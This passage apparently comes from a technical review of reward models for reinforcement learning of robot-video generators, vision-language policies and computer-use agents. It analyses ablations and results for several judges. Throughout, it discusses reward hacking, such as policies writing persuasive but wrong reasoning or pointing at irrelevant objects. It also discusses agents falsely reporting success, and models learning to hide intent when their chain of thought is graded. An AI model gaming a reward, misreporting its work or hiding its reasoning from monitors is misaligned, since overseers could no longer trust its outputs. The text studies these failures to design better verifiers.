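An invalid result means there is no usable score and isn't evidence that the robot failed. A training run could leave such attempts out of the group. Scoring them zero instead would penalize the policy for the judge's failures, and the policy would learn to avoid videos that are hard to assess as well as those in which the robot fails.

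The gate also makes the reward depend heavily on whether the judge finds any progress in an attempt. With clean footage, an attempt rated a total failure scores 0, while one rated as partial progress scores 0.62. Without the gate, the failure would still score 0.30, so the gap would be about half as large. Whether an attempt made any progress is often a matter of judgement. For example, the arm may have closed around the cup without lifting it, or nudged it a little closer to the shelf.

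### The 180-video ablation

Li and colleagues tested the parts of the new judge on 180 videos by adding components and comparing the results. They used two underlying models, ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro and a Qwen model. Their measures included the share of verdicts that a model rated "reasonable" and the number of false rewards given to 60 videos that should have earned nothing.

| Change to the judge | Measure | Doubao | Qwen |
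|---|---|---|---|
| Adding task decomposition | Reasonable verdicts | 77.8% → 86.7% | 77.8% → 76.7% |
| Adding task decomposition | False rewards, of 60 | 47 → 53 | 52 → 52 |
| Adding the failure gate | False rewards, of 60 | 48 → 0 | 51 → 3 |

Task decomposition, which splits the instruction into separate requirements, increased Doubao's share of reasonable verdicts but not Qwen's. If the percentages cover all 180 videos, Doubao gained 16 reasonable verdicts and Qwen lost two. Decomposition did not reduce false rewards with either model, and Doubao gave six more.

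The two measures can't be tracking the same thing. After decomposition, 86.7% of 180 verdicts counted as reasonable and 24 did not, but Doubao gave 53 false rewards. At least 29 of those false rewards must therefore have come with a reasonable verdict. Before decomposition, the minimum was seven.

The formula probably explains this, because a judge can detect that the robot failed, give the task a score of zero and still award up to 0.30 for physics and visuals. If any reward above zero counts as false, breaking the task into requirements can't fix the problem, however accurately the judge checks them. The gate fixes it by cancelling the remaining credit. If this explanation is right, the gate succeeded without improving detection, which means the judge was already detecting nearly all of the failures.

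The ablation also counts false zeros, which are videos that deserved some credit but received none, because a gate could eliminate false rewards simply by cancelling every reward. False zeros do the most harm on difficult tasks. If only one attempt in a group of 16 makes progress and the gate cancels its reward, all 16 rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that attempt.

False rewards are especially harmful in the same situation. If 15 attempts get zero and one gets a positive reward, that attempt's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether its reward was 0.25 or 1. In the June training settings, Li and colleagues capped advantages at 2.5, lower than the usual 5, because the judge's rewards often produced such spikes. The cap limits the damage, but an attempt with a lone false reward would still get the maximum advantage of 2.5.

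Three false rewards in 60 is a rate of 5%. At that rate, a group of 16 failed attempts would contain at least one false reward 56% of the time if errors were independent. Doubao's result of none in 60 is better, but its 95% interval still reaches 6%. It was also measured on a fixed set of videos, not on videos from a policy in training.

The source of the labels is a larger weakness than the sample size. Doubao labelled whether verdicts were reasonable, including its own, using a lenient prompt. A model may rate an explanation as reasonable because it would have written the same one. Decomposition improved results only when Doubao was also the judge. This could be because the labels were biased towards Doubao's own way of breaking down a task, or because Doubao is better at decomposition than Qwen. Human labels would be needed to tell which.

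The labels for reward hacking are automatic too, so a labelling error can make a wrong reward look right. Li and colleagues also used the 180 videos while developing the judge. The drop from 48 to 0 is too large for ordinary tuning to explain, and the formula shows why a gate should cause a large drop. It is much less certain how much of the drop would remain on new tasks or with another video generator.

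These results can't be compared with the June judge's 91% agreement with people, because they come from different videos and neither October measure uses human annotators. *WorldReward*, a reward model for video worlds that respond to camera movements, includes a benchmark of human preferences. A similar benchmark for the October judge would show whether the extra evidence brings its scores closer to human judgments.

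### What happened to the trained policies

Li and colleagues also trained video models with their reward and tested them on the robotics part of PAI-Bench, a benchmark for video generation in physical settings. Its Domain score measures reasoning and whether the actions fit the instruction. Its Quality score measures visual fidelity, and the overall score is the average of the two. The October version reports Domain gains of 0.80, 3.08 and 2.88 points. The first two gains, for Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Kairos-3.0-Robot respectively, also appear in the June version.

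The training method, DynDiff-GRPO, changes how the policy explores as well as how it is rewarded. Video generators of this kind start from noise and gradually remove it. DynDiff-GRPO adds more randomness to the moving parts of the picture and less to the still background, so that attempts at the same task differ mainly in what the robot does. The June version compares it with CPS, an earlier method that spreads the randomness evenly. The table gives the June results. The Quality scores in the first three rows are calculated from the other two columns.

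| Video model and training | Domain | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, before training | 83.61 | 75.23 | 79.42 |
| Cosmos, DynDiff-GRPO | 84.41 | 77.09 | 80.75 |
| Kairos, before training | 83.87 | 76.83 | 80.35 |
| Kairos, CPS at 480 × 832 | 84.03 | 76.58 | 80.31 |
| Kairos, DynDiff-GRPO at 480 × 832 | 85.63 | 76.74 | 81.18 |
| Kairos, DynDiff-GRPO at 640 × 820 | 85.60 | 77.24 | 81.42 |
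| The same model, generating at 720 × 960 | 86.95 | 76.81 | 81.88 |

Cosmos improved mostly in visual quality. Its Quality score rose by 1.86 points and its Domain score by 0.80, although Li and colleagues describe the method as mainly improving the Domain score. The Kairos results fit that description better, since its Quality score hardly changed.

The Kairos gain of 3.08 points depends partly on resolution. At its training resolution, the trained model scored 85.60, 1.73 points above the untrained model. Raising the output resolution to 720 × 960 added the other 1.35 points with no further training. The June version doesn't give the resolution at which the untrained model scored 83.87. If it was lower than 720 × 960, some of the 3.08 points may be available without reinforcement learning.

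Exploration also accounts for a good part of the gain. At the lower resolution, CPS and DynDiff-GRPO used the same starting model and data, and their Domain scores differed by 1.60 points. The model trained with CPS scored only 0.16 points higher than the untrained one. That comparison is rough because the resolutions may differ, but it suggests the June reward did little on its own. A good reward may have an effect only when the group of attempts is more varied, as Li and colleagues argue, or the new exploration method may have helped with any reasonable reward.

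PAI-Bench was not an independent check on the June judge either. Li and colleagues used Qwen3.5 as the judge for the Domain score to match the model behind their reward. If Qwen3.5 fails to detect a physical error, training can make that error more common and the benchmark can miss it too. The gains are small enough for this to matter, and the June version gives no margins of error for them.

The June and October versions report the same Cosmos and Kairos Domain results but describe different reward systems. The June version is dated 19 June, the same day that a preview of Seed 2.1 Pro, which the October version calls Doubao 2.1 Pro, became available to the public, according to ByteDance's *Seed-2.1-Preview Model Release on Arena* (2026). The full release followed on 23 June, according to ByteDance's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026). The matching results don't establish which judge supplied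 the rewards for those two runs, so they aren't separate evidence for the October design.

Neither version includes a training run that changes only the reward. Such a test would train four copies of the same model with the same data, exploration method and number of updates. One copy would use the June judge, one the October judge, and one the October judge without its gate. The fourth would use a single overall mark from the same underlying model, to show whether scoring in parts was worth the extra work. People who didn't know which copy made each video could then judge the results.

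## Scoring the answer, its grounding and the reasoning: Argos and Agent-RRM

A question about a photograph often has a recorded answer, so a reward model can check the outcome more easily than it can in a generated robot video. The reasoning is harder to check, because a policy can pick the right answer by guessing or after describing objects that aren't in the photograph. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) present Argos, a Microsoft Research system that scores the answer, the places in the image that the policy refers to, and the reasoning. They also trained copies of the same model with parts of the reward removed, a test that Reward as an Agent lacks.

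An earlier version of the paper, *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents*, called Argos a "reward agent". Argos is an agent in a limited sense, because it chooses tools for each response but does so only once and doesn't revise its assessment.

### How Argos chooses its tools

The policy is a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, that writes its reasoning and then an answer. When it mentions an object, it gives the object's name and coordinates in the image. A parser extracts the coordinates, the answer and any video time spans. Another model then receives the question, the response, the correct answer and a description of six scoring functions, and lists the functions to run.

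| Scoring function | What it checks | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Whether each point lies on the named object | Photographs and ordinary video |
| Synthetic visual grounding | The same | Charts, diagrams, documents, screenshots |
| Exact match | Whether the answer is identical to the correct one | Multiple choice, yes or no, counts |
| Relative tolerance | Whether a number is within 5% | Measurements and other continuous values |
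| Semantic accuracy | Whether the answer means the same as the correct one | Free text |
| Reasoning quality | Whether the reasoning supports the answer | Optional |

The instructions tell the model to pick one of the two grounding functions and one of the three answer checks, and to add reasoning quality where it matters. This gives 12 possible combinations, and the choice depends mostly on the format of the question, so a few fixed rules might choose as well as the model does. Tan and colleagues didn't test this. The "non-adaptive" verifier in their comparison scores only the answer, so it removes the grounding and reasoning scores along with the choice of tools.

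### What the scores measure

To score grounding in a photograph, Argos uses an object detector to draw a box around each object the policy named. A segmentation model then traces the object's outline within the box. A point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 if it doesn't, and the grounding score $G$ is the average over all points. Detectors can do badly on charts and maps, so for those Argos uses a model that specialises in pointing instead. For videos, the vision-language model GLM-4.5V also checks the frames the policy cited, scoring 1 if they show what the policy described and 0 if they don't.

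The grounding score measures whether objects are where the policy says they are, but not whether they matter to the question. A response with three points, one of them wrong, scores 0.67. If the policy adds three correct points on large, irrelevant objects that are easy to locate, the score rises to 0.83.

For reasoning quality, a larger model calculates how probable the policy's answer is, given the question, the image and the reasoning:

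$$Q = P(\hat{y} \mid q, r, v)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the policy's answer, $q$ the question, $r$ the reasoning and $v$ the image or video. The score should be low when the reasoning points to one answer and the policy then gives another. But it can be high when the reasoning states the answer several times without supporting it, or when the question is so easy that the larger model would give the same answer regardless of the reasoning. The tool-choosing prompt describes this function as assessing logical consistency, self-reflection and freedom from unsupported assumptions, but the probability doesn't measure any of those directly.

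Even the answer checks can accept wrong answers when the correct value is small. Relative tolerance divides the error by the correct value, or by 1 if the correct value is smaller than 1. A response of 0.09 passes when the correct answer is 0.04, although it is more than twice as large. The prompt recommends this check for ratios and probabilities, many of which are below 1.

### A gate on the right answer

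Argos combines the scores with a gate. With the weights that Tan and colleagues used in training, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ \dfrac{1 + G + 0.1\,Q}{2.1} & \text{if the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

A right answer receives between 0.48 and 1, depending mostly on its grounding. The gate gives a wrong answer zero, even if its points are well placed or its reasoning is persuasive. If every attempt in a group is right, an answer-only reward would give GRPO no learning signal, but Argos can still favour the better-grounded attempts. If every attempt is wrong, all the rewards are zero, even for answers that were nearly right.

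Reasoning quality can change the reward by at most 0.05, but it determines the whole update when attempts tie on the more heavily weighted scores. This is because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose four attempts all give the right answer with perfect grounding, and their reasoning scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The rewards are 0.995, 0.995, 0.986 and 0.986, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

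### One sample through the system

Tan and colleagues published several of the worked answers used as demonstrations before reinforcement learning. One example shows a street, with the question "Is there a vehicle with a spare tire visible on its exterior?" and the options no (A) and yes (B). The response goes over the scene, places a "jeep or utility vehicle" at coordinates (408, 179), mentions a spare tyre on its back and answers B.

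The published example doesn't include scores, but we can work them out from Argos's rules. The image is a photograph and the question is multiple choice, so the model should select ordinary visual grounding and exact match, perhaps with reasoning quality. The detector looks for a jeep or utility vehicle, the segmentation model outlines it, and the point scores 1 if it lies inside the outline. If B is correct and $Q$ is 0.9, the reward is 0.995. If the point had landed on the road instead, the reward would be 0.52. Answer A would get a reward of zero.

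The point is labelled only as a vehicle, though, so the grounding check confirms that there is a jeep at those coordinates but not that it has the spare tyre the question is about. A policy that always answered yes and pointed at the nearest vehicle would get nearly full reward whenever yes was correct, and exact match couldn't distinguish it from a policy that saw the tyre.

### The results with parts of the reward removed

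For the comparison, Tan and colleagues started from a model they had already trained on demonstrations. They then trained three copies of it with reinforcement learning on about 1,500 questions each, one with the full reward, one with the reasoning quality score removed, and one with the answer score alone. The first column of figures shows results for the original Qwen model before any of this training.

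| Benchmark | Original model | Answer only | Answer and grounding | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 54.4 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| MindCube (viewpoints) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| CV-Bench (2D and 3D scenes) | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 |
| CounterCurate (left/right, up/down) | 61.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| HallusionBench (hallucination) | 45.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 49.1 |
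| SugarCrepe (caption details) | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| EB-Alfred (household tasks) | 1.9 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| EB-Habitat (moving objects) | 9.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

The full reward beats the answer score alone on seven of the eight benchmarks, and by an average of one point across all eight. Grounding contributes 0.2 points of that average and reasoning quality 0.8, although reasoning has a tenth of the weight. The tie-breaking effect of GRPO could explain this, but so could chance, because the differences are small and the comparison has no margins of error. On EB-Alfred, for example, the rise from 13.1% to 14.3% is about four tasks out of roughly 300.

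The largest gains, 21 points on CounterCurate and 11 on EB-Alfred, appear when the reward contains only the answer score. Argos still contributed to these gains, because Tan and colleagues also used it to select the demonstrations, and only about 3% of the candidate responses were usable. Their main training run, with about 4,500 questions and the full reward, reached 14.7% on EB-Alfred and 20.7% on EB-Habitat. A robot policy built on the resulting model succeeded on 84.2% of simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 80.1% for one built on the original model.

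A second experiment bears more directly on reward hacking. Tan and colleagues trained two copies of the policy on a small set of counting questions, one with the answer score alone and one with Argos, and tested them on 1,500 questions of other kinds. With the answer score alone, the accuracy of the policy's points and its performance on the test questions both fell rapidly. Both held up better with Argos. The more accurate points are expected, since Argos rewards them directly. The performance on unfamiliar questions is better evidence that the extra scores prevented a bad shortcut, though this was a small run on one kind of task.

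They also offer a proof that combining several noisy scores helps. Suppose attempt $a'$ is better than attempt $a$ by a clear margin on each of $m$ qualities. The probability that the combined score fails to rank $a'$ above $a$ is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\, m\, \frac{w_{\min}^2}{w_{\max}^2}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the margin as it appears in the scores, $\sigma$ measures their random error, and $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest weights. With only the answer and grounding scores, equal weights and a margin equal to $\sigma$, this limit is 0.61. Adding reasoning at a tenth of the weight raises it to 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. The proof also assumes that the average error is the same for every attempt, so that it cancels when one compares two of them. A policy that hacks a reward does so by finding attempts with unusually favourable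 errors, and the assumption excludes exactly that.

### Agent-RRM: an analysis, a critique and a score

Argos gives no credit for a wrong answer, which is a serious limitation for a policy that searches the web over many steps. Fan and colleagues built Agent-RRM, released in January 2026, to judge the steps even when the answer is wrong. It reads the whole trajectory, including the policy's written reasoning, without access to the correct answer. It then writes an analysis and a short critique for the policy, and gives a score from 0 to 1.

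The policy has six tools: web search, a page reader, a Python interpreter, a file reader, an image describer and an audio transcriber. Agent-RRM calls no tools and works in a single pass, so it is a reward model for agents but is not itself an agent. It gives the process one overall score, so the reward has separate components only when that score is combined with a check of the final answer.

GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, supplied the training labels. Its instructions list faults to look for, such as unnecessary or missing tool calls, invented file names, unverified guesses and blind trust in a tool's output. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 28,000 of GPT-OSS-120B's assessments and then used reinforcement learning on another 90,000. Agent-RRM therefore learned GPT-OSS-120B's standards. Fan and colleagues don't report how closely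 those standards match human ones. Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench to answer that kind of question.

### Three ways to use the feedback

Fan and colleagues tried three uses of Agent-RRM, with Qwen3-8B as the policy in each.

Reagent-C uses only the critique and involves no training. The policy makes one attempt, reads the critique and tries again, and only the second attempt counts.

Reagent-R uses only the score. The reward for each attempt is

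$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + \lambda R_{\text{model}}$$

where $R_{\text{rule}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{model}}$ is Agent-RRM's score, and $\lambda$ is 0.3.

Reagent-U uses both. During training, the policy makes a first attempt, reads the critique and makes a second attempt. GRPO puts the first and second attempts into one group and compares all their rewards. After training, the policy answers without critiques.

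The "answer only" column in the next table shows results for a policy that Fan and colleagues trained without Agent-RRM. The last row is the average of the other rows.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Reagent-C | Answer only | Reagent-R | Reagent-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text tasks | 21.4 | 25.2 | 34.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
| WebWalkerQA | 29.0 | 35.5 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 46.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
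| xbench | 9.0 | 15.0 | 32.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| HotpotQA | 52.0 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| 2Wiki | 58.0 | 68.9 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Bamboogle | 53.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 |
| MuSiQue | 22.1 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MATH500 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
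| Average | 43.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 55.9 | 58.1 |

Another model marked the final answers against known solutions, so Agent-RRM did not mark them. Adding Agent-RRM's score to the reward improved 11 of the 12 results, all except GSM8K, and raised the average by 3.6 points. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. On the 103 tasks in the GAIA text set, Reagent-R solved three more than the answer-only policy, and Reagent-U solved ten more.

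Critiques aren't Reagent-U's only advantage over Reagent-R, because its training also compares two attempts where Reagent-R's has one. Training a policy on twice as many ordinary attempts would show how much of the remaining 2.2 points comes from the extra attempt. Reagent-C needs a similar control, in which the policy tries again without reading a critique.

Two published examples show why the control matters. In one, the policy had to find the explosive force that Encyclopedia Britannica gives for a catastrophe, then name the American nuclear test with the same yield. It guessed five megatons from search results without opening the Britannica page, and the critique flagged this. On the second attempt, the policy opened the page, found a figure of 15 megatons and correctly answered Bravo, for the Castle Bravo test.

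The other example is a GSM8K problem about four painters who each worked three eighths of a day for three weeks. The policy calculated 189 hours, which is right for each painter, and then wrongly divided by four. The critique mentioned a missing print statement in the code and included the remark that the policy "already had the answer", but it didn't mention the division. The policy corrected that mistake on its own when it tried again. Fan and colleagues present both examples as evidence that the critiques work, but only the Britannica one supports this.

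### When the policy writes for the judge

The painter example also shows a risk in using such a judge as a reward. Agent-RRM was given a confident, orderly solution with a wrong conclusion, and its only criticism was of a detail in the code. If its scores also miss such errors, a policy can increase its reward by writing orderly solutions, whether or not they are correct. Scores for plans are especially easy to raise this way, because a policy can write that it will check two sources and compare them without doing either.

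In Reagent-R, the answer check keeps persuasive text from lifting a wrong answer above a right one, because a wrong answer can earn at most 0.3 and a right one earns at least 1. But when the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, only the judge's scores separate the attempts. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the judge's weight, $\lambda$, then cancels out of the advantages, and a weight of 0.03 would give the judge the same influence as 0.3. Bay and Yearick calculated that such groups can be common when the group size is eight, the size that Fan and colleagues use.

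Fan and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on AIME 2024 and xbench. Results improved at first, levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4, and declined slightly at 0.5, which they attribute to too much emphasis on intermediate steps. This is a sensible test of the mixed groups, where $\lambda$ matters, but it can't show whether the policy was learning merely to raise its score from the judge in the unanimous ones. To check that, one would want the judge's scores and the policy's accuracy throughout training, and a longer run than the 300 steps they used, although Argos's policy needed only about 80.

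Argos has less of this problem, because its gate gives good reasoning no reward unless the answer is right. It can still reward false accounts of how the policy reached that answer, because none of its three scores tests whether the policy did what its reasoning describes. The model that wrote the demonstrations saw each image alongside a copy with coordinates drawn on it, but the policy saw only the original. In one published demonstration, about a map of the continents, the reasoning refers to "the second image (with coordinate overlays)" and treats it as confirmation that the highlighted area is Antarctica. This teaches the policy to report looking at an image it doesn't have. The demonstration still passed Argos's filter, presumably because the answer was right and the point fell on the land.

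### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

Research, including OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), has found that rewarding a model's visible reasoning can improve results in the short run but can also teach the model to hide its intent while some of its misbehaviour continues.

OpenAI says it doesn't show automated graders the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers) during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and its initial guidelines for that documentation include technical safeguards. OpenAI has another reason to protect the reasoning, which it uses for monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention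 to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out.

However, graders did read the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitoring, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with its analysis. This is reassuring about those runs, but it is weaker evidence about a system such as Agent-RRM, which grades the reasoning in every attempt by design.

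The case for process scores is strongest on hard tasks. Suppose the policy makes four wrong attempts at the Britannica question. The first opens the right page and finds 15 megatons but names the wrong test, while the others guess from search results. An answer-only reward gives all four zero, and so does Argos's gate. If Agent-RRM scores the first 0.8 and the others 0.2, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The policy learns to open the page, which is most of what it needed to learn. Without a process score, it learns nothing from the question until an attempt happens to succeed. An 8-billion-parameter policy that solves a third of GAIA's text tasks may have many groups in which every attempt fails.

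The benefit depends on the judge recognising the real near miss. If it gives the 0.8 to an attempt that says checking sources is important but never opens one, training reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would the real near miss.

A judge doesn't need the written reasoning to make this distinction, though. The record of tool calls shows that one attempt opened the Britannica page and the others didn't. Many of the faults listed in the instructions for Agent-RRM's labels, including repeated calls, badly formed arguments and invented file names, also appear in that record. A grader given only the calls, their results and the final answer could credit near misses and still follow OpenAI's practice. It would miss faults that appear only in the reasoning, such as an assumption the policy never tested, and on a task like the painters' it would have little to judge besides the code. Fan and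 colleagues didn't test such a version, so we don't know how much of the 3.6-point gain would remain.

A policy can also game a record of tool calls, for example by opening pages it doesn't use. But a grader can inspect the result of each call, whereas it has nothing comparable to inspect when the policy only writes that it was careful. A verifier that can act in the environment can also check what the calls changed.

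## Checking the outcome by acting: verifiers for computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its screenshots often don't show whether it succeeded. An agent might change a setting, close the window and report that the job is done, and the last screenshot would show the same desktop whether or not the program had stored the change. Saved files and background processes are similarly hard to check from screenshots.

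For a computer-use agent, planning means choosing the next operation, such as opening a menu. Grounding means finding the right element on the screen, and the outcome is the final state of the system. A grounding error can be hard to spot afterwards, because a click that misses a button by a few pixels may leave the screen looking much the same as a successful click would.

### How VAGEN checks an attempt

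VAGEN, which Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in February in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, deals with the missing evidence by using the computer itself after the policy has finished. The trajectory it receives is

$$\mathcal{T} = \{q, s_1, (r_1, a_1), \dots, s_{n-1}, (r_{n-1}, a_{n-1}), s_n\}$$

where $q$ is the instruction, $s_i$ the state of the computer at step $i$ (including a screenshot), $r_i$ the policy's written reasoning and $a_i$ its action. VAGEN returns 1 for success or 0 for failure, with a low, medium or high confidence that plays no part in training. The reward is therefore a pure outcome score.

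First, a language model condenses the policy's text to one sentence per step, keeping what the policy reported seeing and doing and discarding its plans. The verifier then starts with the instruction, this summary and the last screenshot, and stops if they are conclusive. Otherwise it looks up earlier screenshots, and if those don't settle the question, it runs shell commands or Python code, or uses the mouse and keyboard. It can take at most 30 steps. The stages are ordered from least to most effort and any of them can produce the verdict, whereas each stage of the June robot judge had a threshold to pass.

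In one published example, the policy had to turn on Do Not Disturb on an Ubuntu computer. It opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The policy reported success. The verifier checked the screenshots from before and after the click, but they didn't show whether the setting was on, so it took a new one. This showed a software-update notification, which suggested that Do Not Disturb might be off. The verifier opened the wrong menu, pressed Escape, then found the notification panel and saw that the switch was off. It confirmed this with shell commands and returned a failure with high confidence.

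### Agreement with scripts and with people

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark in which a hand-written script checks each task. The attempts came from a strong policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed the scripts' checks on 55.9% of tasks, and a weak one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which passed on 22.4%.

The scripts make mistakes too. Two annotators reviewed the attempts the scripts had marked as failures, and for the strong policy they agreed that 34 of about 159 had succeeded. One script rejected a photo of Mount Hua because the policy had named the file "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of accepted names. Another failed a policy for changing Chrome's language through the command line instead of the settings page. A manual audit of the attempts the scripts had passed found no errors. Even a perfect judge would therefore agree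 with the scripts on only about 91% of the strong policy's attempts.

Every judge in the next table uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its underlying model. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Judge | Evidence | Strong policy, scripts | Strong policy, people | Weak policy, scripts | Weak policy, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 70.2 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| WebRL | Last screenshot, list of actions | 73.9 | 79.8 | 75.1 | 82.2 |
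| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 77.2 | 83.7 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots, policy's text and actions | 78.1 | 84.7 | 77.8 | 85.3 |
| ProRe | Trajectory, probes of the system | 80.2 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 88.4 |
| VAGEN | Trajectory, probes of the system | 83.1 | 92.9 | 85.0 | 93.4 |

A judge that marked every attempt by the weak policy as a failure would agree with the scripts 77.6% of the time, more often than DigiRL or WebRL. VAGEN's lead over ProRe, which also probes the system, is clearer. ProRe splits the work between a model that plans the probes and an agent that carries them out, and the planner cannot directly access the trajectory or the computer. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks where VAGEN has no shell or Python, its lead when judging the stronger policy shrinks to about two tasks (93.1% against 91.4%).

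The human labels have a small inconsistency. For the weak policy, the published precision and recall imply 111 true successes when the judge is VAGEN, 107 when it is ZeroGUI and 102 when it is DigiRL. The script-based figures suggest that every judge assessed the same attempts, in which case these numbers should be equal. The discrepancy can't explain VAGEN's lead, because its accuracy would still be about 91% if nine of its correct passes were labelling errors in its favour.

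By the same calculation, VAGEN marked 13 of the weak policy's 250 failures as successes, a false-success rate of 5.2%, which is about the same as the October robot judge's rate with Qwen. VAGEN's training also used groups of 16, so in groups where every attempt failed, false rewards would be about as common as with the robot judge.

Cui and colleagues explain the accuracy partly by arguing that checking a task is easier than doing it. They compare Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55.9% success rate as a policy with its 83.1% as a verifier. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a verifier only chooses between two answers, and one that marked every attempt as a success would also score 55.9%. The idea is still plausible for many tasks. Buying a book requires searching for it, ordering it and paying, while checking the purchase may only require looking at the order page.

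### What acting adds and what it costs

Cui and colleagues also removed parts of VAGEN one at a time. They give accuracy and F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, but not the number of false successes. One can recover it for the weak policy, because the scripts passed 81 of its attempts. If a judge makes $E$ errors in total, the number of attempts it wrongly passes is

$$FP = E - 81 + \frac{F_1 E}{2(1-F_1)}$$

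The third column below shows the results.

| Judge | Accuracy against scripts | Passed, of 280 that the scripts failed | Screenshots used | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN | 85.0% | 43 | 10.9 | 1,104 |
| No shell or Python | 84.5% | 44 | 17.6 | 1,507 |
| No mouse and keyboard | 80.9% | 55 | 6.9 | 693 |
| No tools that act | 79.2% | 59 | 5.9 | 582 |
| No look-up of earlier screenshots | 82.2% | about 50 | 17.4 | 1,647 |
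| No fixed order of stages | 82.5% | 49 | 12.7 | 1,256 |
| No summary of the policy's text | 82.8% | 53 | 11.5 | 1,193 |
| ProRe | 81.2% | 48 | 23.6 | 1,884 |
| ZeroGUI | 78.9% | 53 | 14.6 | 884 |

People judged 30 of the 43 attempts that VAGEN passed and the scripts failed to be real successes, so the differences between rows mean more than the totals. Without any tools for acting on the computer, the verifier passed 16 more attempts that the scripts had failed. The mouse and keyboard prevent most of these extra passes. The shell and Python hardly affect the number of false successes, but they reduce the number of screenshots needed, since one command can replace several clicks.

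Removing the summary of the policy's text also lowered the verifier's accuracy on the weak policy's attempts. The verifier passed ten more failed attempts, although it recognised two more successful ones. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to the weak policy's reasoning, which contains many errors and invented details. For the strong policy, removing the summary lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

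VAGEN takes about 15 steps to check one of the weak policy's attempts, compared with about 25 for ProRe. VAGEN uses fewer screenshots than ZeroGUI but more output tokens. These counts don't include the computer time needed to keep each attempt's machine running until the check is finished. Each training batch has eight tasks with 16 attempts per task, so checking one batch takes nearly 2,000 steps.

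Another way to check more is to run the whole verification several times and take a majority vote. This helped VAGEN more than it helped the other judges. Cui and colleagues told the verifier to inspect the system without changing it, so that the computer didn't have to be restored between checks. Voting also improved accuracy without that restriction, though slightly less.

A verifier can also pick the best of several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the verifier is right with probability $a$ on successes and failures alike, the chance that the chosen attempt is a success approaches

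$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

as the number of attempts grows. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, raising the verifier's accuracy from 85% to 93% raises this limit from 59% to 77%. The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. On a task that the policy never solves, extra attempts only give the verifier more chances to pass a failure.

Training on VAGEN's verdicts improved UI-TARS-1.5-7B more than training on those of any other judge tested. GRPO on 6,000 synthetic tasks raised the policy's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN, and to 30.5% with ProRe. The benchmark's scripts measured success, so the gain doesn't depend on how VAGEN would score the policy.

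### Writing the criteria before judging

Some false successes are visible on the screen, but the judge passes them because it checks the wrong thing. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policy had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note but put it below the existing sentence. ZeroGUI and another judge, OS-Themis, both passed the attempt because they misread the order of the lines. Operating the computer wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the final screenshot already showed the mistake.

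Their system, AdaptRubric, released in August, writes down what counts as success before it looks at the attempt. It first assigns the instruction to one of eight families, such as creating and editing, deleting, or sending a message. Each family has a fixed rubric with steps to check and common mistakes. A model then adds at most two checks based on the exact wording of the instruction, or none if it finds no reliable ones. For the note, it added a check that the new text comes before everything else. A vision-language model receives these criteria with up to ten screenshots and returns a pass or a fail. (Trees of criteria, which also record how the checks depend on one another, come up later.)

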